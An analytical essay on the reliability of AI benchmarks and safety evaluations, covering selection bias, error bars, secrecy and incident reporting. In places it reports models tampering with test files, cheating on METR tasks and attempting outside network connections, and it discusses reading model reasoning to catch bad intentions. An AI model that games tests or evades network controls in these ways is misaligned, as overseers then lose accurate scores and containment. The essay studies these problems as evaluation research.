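| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A 22-point lead on the Arena's scale is small in practice, since people would prefer the leading model only about 53 percent of the time. But the top models' scores are close together, so a small lead can move a model up several places in the ranking and bring it news coverage.

Real variants differ in quality, so the choice is not all luck. If their true quality varies as much as the luck does, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 2.8 standard errors above the average, and half of that lead will be real. Choosing that variant is sensible, and the company only has to score it again with new votes to remove the part of the lead that came from luck.

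Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures conflict, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and, as they disclose, had its own models on the leaderboard. Their basic statistical point does not depend on the simulation or their motives.

Private testing also gave companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received less than a third. When the researchers replaced part of a model's training data with Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

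A developer can make the same mistake internally, without any leaderboard. If a team tests 27 versions of a safeguard on one set of attacks and keeps the version that blocks the most, that version's score will overstate how well it works. Managers may then release a model because of the inflated score, which is more serious than the undeserved publicity a company gets from a public leaderboard.

### How the norm stands in 2026

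Researchers know about these problems, but their habits have been slow to change. In *Position*, an ICML paper, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains of "benchmark myopia". When a team changes several things at once and the score goes up, nobody can tell which change helped, and results that would explain the mechanism go unreported. Diaz-Rodriguez also complains that an incentive to beat the record favours laboratories that can afford the largest experiments, which is plausible, though the paper makes an argument rather than presenting counts.

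Companies have begun to audit the benchmarks they compete on. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real problems from open-source software, and tests check its fixes. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software developers checked the problems for faults. In February 2026 the company published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

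That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A model that wrote correct code every time could lose up to 16 points, and one that had memorized the published fixes could get some of them back. Rankings near the top of the table may have depended more on memorization than on skill. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the audit, although a company loses little by retiring a test on which it can no longer stand out. A replacement needs the same scrutiny, and OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

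A score can also depend heavily on the harness, the program that presents the task to the model and passes on its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

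The foundation uses 62.7 percent to compare Astra with other companies' models, which is reasonable because the standard harness is the same for everyone. OpenAI emphasises that Astra has saturated the benchmark. The higher figure matters more for safety, because a developer that wants to know what a model could do if misused should assume that somebody will build the better harness. A test for dangerous abilities that uses a poor harness could miss more than a third of what the model can do.

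### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used the title word to mean presenting an improvement in general capability as progress in safety. They scored a range of language models on ordinary capability benchmarks and statistically combined each model's results into one number. They then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with that number.

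Models' general capability correlated closely with their scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests of whether they repeat common misconceptions and whether they recognize ordinary moral judgements. It correlated only weakly with scores on tests of social bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models appeared more dangerous because they knew more.

Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than the last one on a truthfulness test. If other models of similar capability typically gain 18 points without special safety work, the safety team can claim credit for about two. A company that announces all 20 points as safety progress may be quoting an accurate score, but the announcement misleads readers about the source of the improvement.

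Such a benchmark can still be useful despite the correlation, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer for a patient who asks it about a drug. But the same increase in capability may also make the model better at breaking into computers, which the truthfulness score does not measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, cites the finding as one more reason to doubt current tests. It notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so the problem may also affect regulators' decisions.

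### Why a good safety score can describe an unsafe system

A safety benchmark usually tests a model, which is one component of the product that people use. Kroll and colleagues hold that safety belongs to the whole system, and a simple calculation illustrates the difference. If a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, and each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting an answer. If the company locks an account after three refusals, that chance falls to 3 percent unless the user opens another account, even though the model and its benchmark score stay the same.

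*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues that machine learning researchers often treat benchmark performance as sufficient evidence of real-world benefits. It contrasts a research paper's claim that face recognition was approaching human performance with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a system misidentified him. An accuracy score does not measure what officers will do with a match, or whether they will look for other evidence first.

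Agents widen this gap. The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions, the other programs it can reach and whether anyone is watching it. Staff can change all of these in an afternoon without modifying the model, and nobody would think to rerun the benchmark.

### Rankings, operating limits and deviations

An operating limit is a fixed value beyond which someone has to act, whatever anyone else is doing. The Chernobyl reactor should have had one at 700 megawatts. Engineers can set such a limit because they know roughly what happens beyond it.

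A ranking only compares models with one another, so a rival's release can change a model's rank without changing how dangerous the model is. Suppose one company's model refuses 97 percent of dangerous requests and its closest rival's refuses 95 percent. The first company can truthfully claim the state of the art in safety. But if people send its model 100,000 such requests a day, the model complies with 3,000 of them. If the company had set a limit of ten a day, it would have to stop, despite ranking first.

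This makes it hard to say what counts as a "deviation", which assumption 1 requires people to recognize. If the only standard is the last best score, researchers who get a lower score are disappointed and try something else. They have no obvious reason to treat the lower score as a warning.

Comparing each model only with the one before it also allows a slow decline. Suppose a company accepts any new model whose refusal rate on dangerous requests is at most half a percentage point below its predecessor's, since a difference that small could be noise. If the rate starts at 99 percent and falls by the full half point with each of ten releases, it ends at 94 percent, and the model complies with six times as many dangerous requests as it did at the start. The standard itself moves here, unlike in Vaughan's normalization of deviance, so an auditor who checked every release against the rule would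 find nothing wrong.

Unexpectedly good results can also be a sign of error, but the field rewards them. An airline would check the gauge if a plane used a third less fuel than its engines should need, whereas a researcher whose model beats the record by a wide margin gets a publication. When Tom's model jumped from 60 to 69 percent on the coding benchmark, the jump was a sign that something odd had happened, but the company saw a method worth copying.

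To deal with part of this, a developer could record its expected range of scores before testing a model and investigate any result above or below that range. Staff already do something like this with the prediction error during pretraining, where Assumption 1 holds reasonably well because they can use scaling laws to predict the error. For most abilities, the expected range would be wide enough that a real anomaly could fall inside it. A forecast is the wrong standard for behaviour such as tampering with tests, because staff who correctly predicted that a model would tamper in 5 percent of its attempts would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

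## Re-analyses of published results that show missing failures and missing error bars

To judge whether a model's score is unexpected, a developer needs to know how much such scores vary by chance and how often similar experiments have failed. Machine learning papers often leave out both. Researchers have measured how much is missing by repeating published experiments and by checking what large samples of papers report.

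### Why failed experiments disappear

Positive-results bias means that experiments that worked are more likely to be published than equally careful ones that did not. It affects every science but is probably stronger in machine learning than in most, partly because trying again takes so little time. A medical trial can take years, while a researcher with a small model can change the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, and have a new result the same day.

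Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. Their experiments detect 80 percent of the working ideas and give false positives for 5 percent of the others. This produces 80 real successes and 45 false ones, so 36 percent of the successes are false. If each team retries a failed idea up to twice with new seeds and reports any success, there are 99 real successes and 128 false ones, and the false share rises to 56 percent. This happens without anyone inventing data, and a reader who sees only the successes can't tell whether teams retried their failed ideas.

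Medicine limits the problem by registering trials. Companies that want American approval for a drug must register their trials with the regulator in advance, and in 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used those records to check the journal literature on 12 antidepressants. The regulator considered 38 of the 74 trials positive. Journals had published 51 of the 74, and 48 of those appeared positive in print. Turner's team could count the missing trials because the regulator had a list of all of them. Nobody keeps a public list of training runs, so readers cannot find out how many attempts came before a published success.

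Reviewers add to the bias by rewarding improvement. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that they also tend to mistake size and complexity for depth. If so, reviewers are likely to undervalue a small, clean experiment that shows an idea failing, both because it reports no improvement and because it is small and simple.

### Repeating other people's experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016), although it was due only to chance. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one division doesn't show how often such a large difference would occur. But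 researchers at the time seldom used more than five runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

The choice of software mattered even more. Three existing programs for the same algorithm earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the task. A team whose new method beats the third program has learned little about whether it would beat the first.

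Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) looked for the sources of this variation in five tasks, including image recognition and language understanding. They changed one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. The largest source was the choice of examples for training and testing. The network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much variance, yet many researchers varied only those. The overall variation was about as large as a typical published improvement on the previous record. The team recommends varying everything at once. In their experiments, this came close to an ideal estimate with about one fiftieth of the computation.

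Repeating a run does not help if the test itself is faulty. One such fault is data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into training and inflates the score. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton compiled known cases from 294 papers in 17 fields, a list that later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also re-examined studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. In one, researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better than the older methods.

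The 648 papers are only the known cases, so they don't give a rate, and the list may have grown partly because more people were looking. Most come from fields that use machine learning as a tool. A rate exists for one small area, predicting software faults. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier audit by the same team that found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers. Many others reported too little for anyone to check.

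Chance also affects the scores of more recent models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested small models that other teams had trained to solve mathematics problems. One of the tests, the 2024 AIME exam, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds, and running the same model on different computers could change its score by up to 8 points.

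The team that made the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent from reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged scores over ten runs and found no statistically significant difference on AIME between the original model, at 28.7 percent, and the three OpenRS versions, at 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0 and also improved on other tests. Gains from training on worked solutions also remained in the retest. The retest therefore showed which methods worked and which had only seemed to, a distinction readers could not have made from the original papers. It provides little evidence about reinforcement learning at frontier developers, who use far larger models and much more computing.

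### What papers report now

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers that offered their code and used open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. The rise began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so the checklists cannot explain all of it.

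Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent. They assumed, without rerunning any experiments, that 86 percent of papers with open code and data are reproducible, and 33 percent of those with open data alone. These rates come from an earlier study that reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data and five of 15 with open data alone. Six of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 49 to 97 percent. Coakley and colleagues allow for this in their error bars, but their estimate is still much less certain than the count of papers that shared code.

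Their seven measures of good documentation do not include error bars, the ranges that show how far chance could have moved a result. Counts of those are less encouraging. Bean and colleagues' figure for language model benchmark papers was 16 percent. In medical imaging, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) checked all 221 papers on outlining structures in images at a leading 2023 conference. More than half did not assess variability at all, and one gave confidence intervals. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined 347 papers and found that unsupported claims to outperform rivals were common. These counts cast doubt on Navaie's claim that mainstream machine learning papers routinely report confidence intervals or p-values.

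Some conferences now ask authors whether they reported error bars and let them explain why if they did not. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) says that repeating full training runs was not feasible on its computing budget. That is a fair reason not to repeat training but a weaker one for not repeating tests, because running a finished model several more times takes far less computation than training it again.

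Error bars are even more necessary for agents, because each run can take a different path from the first few steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of the model's choices. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. Most papers report a single run, so a claimed improvement of two or three points may be noise.

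Repeated attempts also show how consistent an agent is, which an average does not. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems per attempt on average. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. A company that wants to rely on such an agent should look at the share it solves every time, while one testing whether a model can break into computers should look at the share solved at least once, because an attacker can keep trying.

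Outsiders may not be able to tell why two scores for the same model differ. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older, simpler ones. The twelve papers are well known and not a representative sample, but the gap is a concern because agents have more settings to describe.

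### How many trials a claim needs

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent draws from a larger set, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the usual 95 percent range runs from about 76.5 to 83.5. When two models are compared, both scores contribute error, and the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points. A lead therefore needs to be about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

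Testers can measure the gap more precisely by comparing the models question by question, as Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Questions that are easy for both models or hard for both do not help to separate them. If only one model is right on 50 of the 500 questions, and both are right or both wrong on the rest, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, so a lead of 3 points is fairly convincing.

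This formula gives a standard error of zero when a model passes every trial of a safety test, as if the testers had proved that the model never fails. They should instead find the highest failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3 / n.

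| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A company that receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day and sets a limit of ten harmful answers would thus need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that it meets the limit. If the model fails once during the test, the number rises to about 47,000. Few manual tests are that large. Automated tests can be, but their trials may not be independent. If testers write 30 prompts and produce 1,000 slight variations of each, the evidence may be much weaker than the table suggests.

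The trials also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. The arithmetic therefore gives only the minimum number of trials.

### When scoring matters more than sampling

A scoring decision can change a result far more than chance does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long, if it counts as success. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

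The lower figure is more useful to anyone who wants to give the model real work, because it doesn't count cheated tasks as finished. The higher figure shows that the model often found a way to get credit without doing the intended tasks, so it doesn't measure ability at them. The cheating is a safety finding, and publishing a single time horizon would have hidden it. METR told readers more by reporting how the result depends on the scoring than it would have by putting a narrow error bar around either figure.

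Tom faced the same choice when his model edited its test files. A careful paper would have reported the model's score when it could edit the files, its score when they were locked, and how often it tampered with them.

### A proposed code for safety claims

Journals and conferences could require such reporting. Navaie's July 2026 paper proposes a code called ECAISA for research on AI safety and alignment, because this research often has to show that something will not happen. Under the code's eight principles, researchers should, among other things, register their plans in advance, report null and negative results, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. They should also keep a register of what they do not know and have at least one independent and hostile team try to replicate any major safety claim.

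Reviewers would score a paper on each of the eight principles as absent, partial or met. The requirements would depend on how people will use the claim. Exploratory work would mostly have to label its conjectures, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a committee would have to sign a public record of what they withheld and why. A lottery would choose some of the important claims for independent checking, so that a laboratory could not submit only its strongest work.

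The code addresses the right problem, because under it researchers report failures as well as successes and have their work checked by people who want to find faults. But it is unfinished, since its eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in one table and "decision relevance" in another. Navaie recognizes that a laboratory adopting the code on its own would take on burdens that its rivals avoid, and therefore suggests that conferences or funders make it compulsory.

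Part of his evidence that alignment research needs the code is a pilot study in which he checked ten papers for five good practices.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% range for all such papers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–28% |
| Limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

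Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. This is plausible, but ten papers are weak evidence for it. If a tenth of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would include no such paper about 35 percent of the time, and if a fifth did, about 11 percent of the time. The ranges in the table also hold only if the papers are typical and Navaie classified them correctly, and nobody else has checked his classifications. He calls the results indicative and plans a random sample of at least 30 papers with two readers.

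The results of a second exercise in the same paper agree less with the pilot's than Navaie suggests. He scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and a second reader checked three of them. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his results table shows averages of 0.75 to 1.00 for three of the four groups and zero only for papers on safety testing. The scoring rules also give credit for releasing materials designed for outside checking, so some of these points may not show that anyone did the checking.

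### Remedies and objections

Other proposals try to change what researchers can publish. Florian Karl and colleagues argued in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) that the field should treat publishing negative results as normal, because the demand for better performance wastes effort and creates bad incentives. Since 2020, the workshop series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* has accepted papers with negative results.

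The obvious objection to publishing failures is that there are too many ways to fail. An idea may be wrong, or the researcher may have chosen a bad learning rate or made a programming mistake, and a reviewer can seldom tell which. A negative result is worth a paper only if the researcher gave the idea a fair chance, which can take more work than showing that it succeeded once. For ordinary failures, it would be easier and nearly as useful to add a line to a shared log with what the team tried, how many times, and what happened. But hiring committees do not reward log entries, so employers would have to ask for them.

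In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. This would give people who find errors a respected place to publish, which matters because a flawed paper can collect hundreds of citations before anyone contradicts it. The track might also encourage attacks on rivals, so the original researchers should have a right to reply.

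A refutations track could create its own publication bias, because it would publish failed replications but not successful ones. Readers would then underestimate how many published results replicate. Conferences could avoid this by accepting replications based on their design, before anyone knows the outcome, as some psychology journals already do.

Error bars are the easiest remedy to adopt because they need no new venue and little extra work, but the simplest ones can be too narrow. In 2025, Sam Bowyer and colleagues warned against using the standard approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which include many tests for rare and dangerous abilities. Error bars also account only for the kinds of variation their author considered. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites studies in which changing only a prompt's format greatly changed accuracy, and rewording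 the instructions changed which model ranked first. A narrow error bar may make a score look more reliable even if the score depends on the wording of one prompt.

### Unpublished failures and unreported near misses

Suppose Tom tries a new way of scoring his model's attempts during training. The model's benchmark result falls by four points, so he abandons the idea and doesn't publish the result. In two of the run's 5,000 recorded attempts, the model also tried to connect to a computer outside the company and a network rule blocked it, but Tom doesn't report this near miss.

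Tom's team knows about the failed experiment, so it is hidden mainly from other researchers. Some of them will waste time on the same idea, and others will overrate similar ideas that happened to succeed once. Many companies also withhold results from outsiders for commercial reasons, but they can still let their own staff search old runs.

The near miss is hidden from people much closer to Tom. The security team does not know that a single rule prevented an outside connection, and colleagues who train similar models do not know to look for the behaviour. Tom himself may not know, because he had no reason to read the records of a run he had already abandoned.

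Publishing the experiment would not reveal the near miss. A paper on negative results would report the four-point drop, and a reviewer would be right to ignore two attempts in 5,000 when judging the idea. The security team needs to hear about those two attempts the same day, because the next model may run on a computer that does not have the rule.

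## Company records of what is published, withheld and promised

AI companies use publication rules to control what outsiders can learn. They write these rules mainly to protect trade secrets, but the rules can also keep news of a near miss like Tom's from reaching other companies. Papers, technical reports and safety policies show how companies have tightened this control over about a decade.

### From open publication to the GPT-4 report

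When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Other company labs also published freely. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

OpenAI began withholding some of its work in 2019, when it described GPT-2 in a paper but at first released only a small version of the model, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 still gave the network's size, its design and the mix of training data.

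The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023 gave detailed test results but left out the network's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that the company had been wrong to share so openly in its early years (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, 2023).

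In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI largely abandoned Merton's norm of sharing findings but left some room for his norm of organized scepticism. Outsiders could test GPT-4 through OpenAI's service and dispute the reported scores, but they had to trust OpenAI's own check for test questions in the training data because they could not search the data themselves.

### Publication review and transparency scores

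Google DeepMind also seems to have become more restrictive about publishing. The *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former research scientists for *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025). They described stricter review, more colleagues to convince, and a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. One scientist could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

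An employee also said that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. According to the same employee, it blocked another paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the employee's account is right, the first case matters more for safety because users would have learned something unfavourable about a product they were using.

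*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The last two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The low scores on use and effects are a concern because outsiders would look there for evidence of harm.

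### Theorems from an unreleased model

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Mathematicians can judge a Lean proof without trusting OpenAI or knowing how the model works, so sceptics can check this release more easily than most machine learning papers. But the 722 manuscripts do not show how reliable the model is, because that depends on how many problems it attempted. Its success rate would be 72 percent if it attempted 1,000 problems, but less than 1 percent if it attempted 100,000. Safety claims are also harder to check, because no equivalent of Lean can verify that a model will not attack other people's computers. Outsiders therefore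 need to see the tests, the failures and often the methods.

### Three reasons for secrecy

A company may withhold information to protect its business, to keep it from people who would misuse it, or to avoid embarrassment.

Commercial secrecy mostly covers methods. It can also cover failed experiments, since knowing which ideas did not work saves a rival time. Companies have less commercial reason to hide incidents, because a rival gains little from learning that an agent got past a network rule.

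Security is a good reason to withhold weapon-making instructions, a model's weights and the details of unfixed flaws. But it usually justifies delaying an incident report rather than suppressing it, because many of these details can come out later. Software companies, for example, often publish a flaw once they have repaired it.

Companies that withhold information to protect their reputations mainly withhold reports of failures and incidents, which are what others most need to hear about. They seldom give reputation as their reason, so outsiders have to infer it. Lawsuits make companies more reluctant to publish these reports, because opposing lawyers can use whatever a company admits.

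Commercial and security reasons for withholding information can apply to the same facts. In November 2026 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

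Either reason would lead to the same redactions, so the redactions don't show which mattered more. METR could still say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and could list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they wouldn't know if a company had quietly blocked a paper.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between how fast its research is going and why. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The company also reports weak results, such as 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models, and wants the law to require such reports from every developer.

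California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has disclosed about its incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says it received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI had promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents "even when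 significance is uncertain". The complaint gives only the state's side, and no court had ruled on it. But OpenAI has an obvious reason to be careful about what it gives an opponent in court, even if the same details would help other developers.

### How pilots share mistakes without publicity

In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of unsafe events. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead.

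A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened on a form and gives a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and send an alert if they see an urgent hazard. They can phone the reporter for more detail. They then return the strip, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing. Before adding the report to a public database, they remove anything that would identify the people or the airline. The system is confidential rather than anonymous, because analysts know who the reporter is for as long as they need to ask questions.

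The public learns what went wrong but not who did it, and no airline has to publish its business plans. Sharing reports among rivals also helps them recognize rare faults, because staff can easily dismiss a single case as a fluke. Suppose a fault in training software appears in one run out of 500, and each of five developers makes 200 comparable runs a year. A single developer has a 6 percent chance of seeing the fault at least twice that year, while five that combine their reports have a 59 percent chance.

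Reporting is voluntary, so the database does not measure how common a fault is. It does show that people can learn about safety without full openness, provided that somebody protects the reporters and pools their reports.

### What AI developers have instead

AI developers have parts of such a system. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel for serious concerns, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office can keep the reports out of public records and is due to publish anonymized summaries from 2027. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

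| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | Who else learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation staff | NASA, which cannot punish them | Anyone |
| Internal channel under SB 53 | Certain staff | Their employer | Nobody outside, as a rule |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Mainly companies | A state office | Readers of the yearly summary |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Companies | Other member companies | Members only |
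| Outside evaluators | Staff they speak to | The evaluator | Readers of what it may publish |

Tom's near miss fits none of these well. His model's two blocked connections would probably not count as a critical incident, and he could not report them to a neutral body that would remove his name and warn people training similar models elsewhere.

Outside evaluators come closest to NASA's role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their evidence and conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's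 own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR can publish without approval and publicly question redactions, but SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing biological and chemical risks, still needs permission to publish.

But companies choose their own evaluators, unlike the airlines, which did not choose NASA. Reuters also found that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. That would help, but evaluators would interview only the people they think to ask, and Tom may not be one of them.

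### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to an argument about the design of future models. Current models write out much of their reasoning, which lets staff check it for bad intentions. OpenAI used this written reasoning to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni and others wanted companies to agree not to build models that reason without leaving a readable record.

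On 1 September *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", and the company opened a leak inquiry. Security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The company dismissed all three about a week later.

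OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), research leaders wrote that the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said they actively encourage critical debate. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the decision.

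The company has a reasonable interest in punishing leaks, and safety staff share it. If leaks went unpunished, managers would show secret designs to fewer people, and would probably exclude the researchers and evaluators who look for hazards in them.

The three deny leaking anything. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to *The Information*. OpenAI has not published its evidence,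 so outsiders can't tell who is right.

Staff who remain at OpenAI have much the same problem. The Wall Street Journal quotes Korbak as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is an interested witness, and nobody has published a count of how many feel this way. But some fear would be natural, because Reason's just culture requires that people know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and OpenAI has not met that condition. If OpenAI had said that someone sent a particular secret to a particular person, the statement would mainly have deterred leaking. It gave no such detail, so a cautious employee may avoid everything the three were known for, including legitimate conversations with evaluators.

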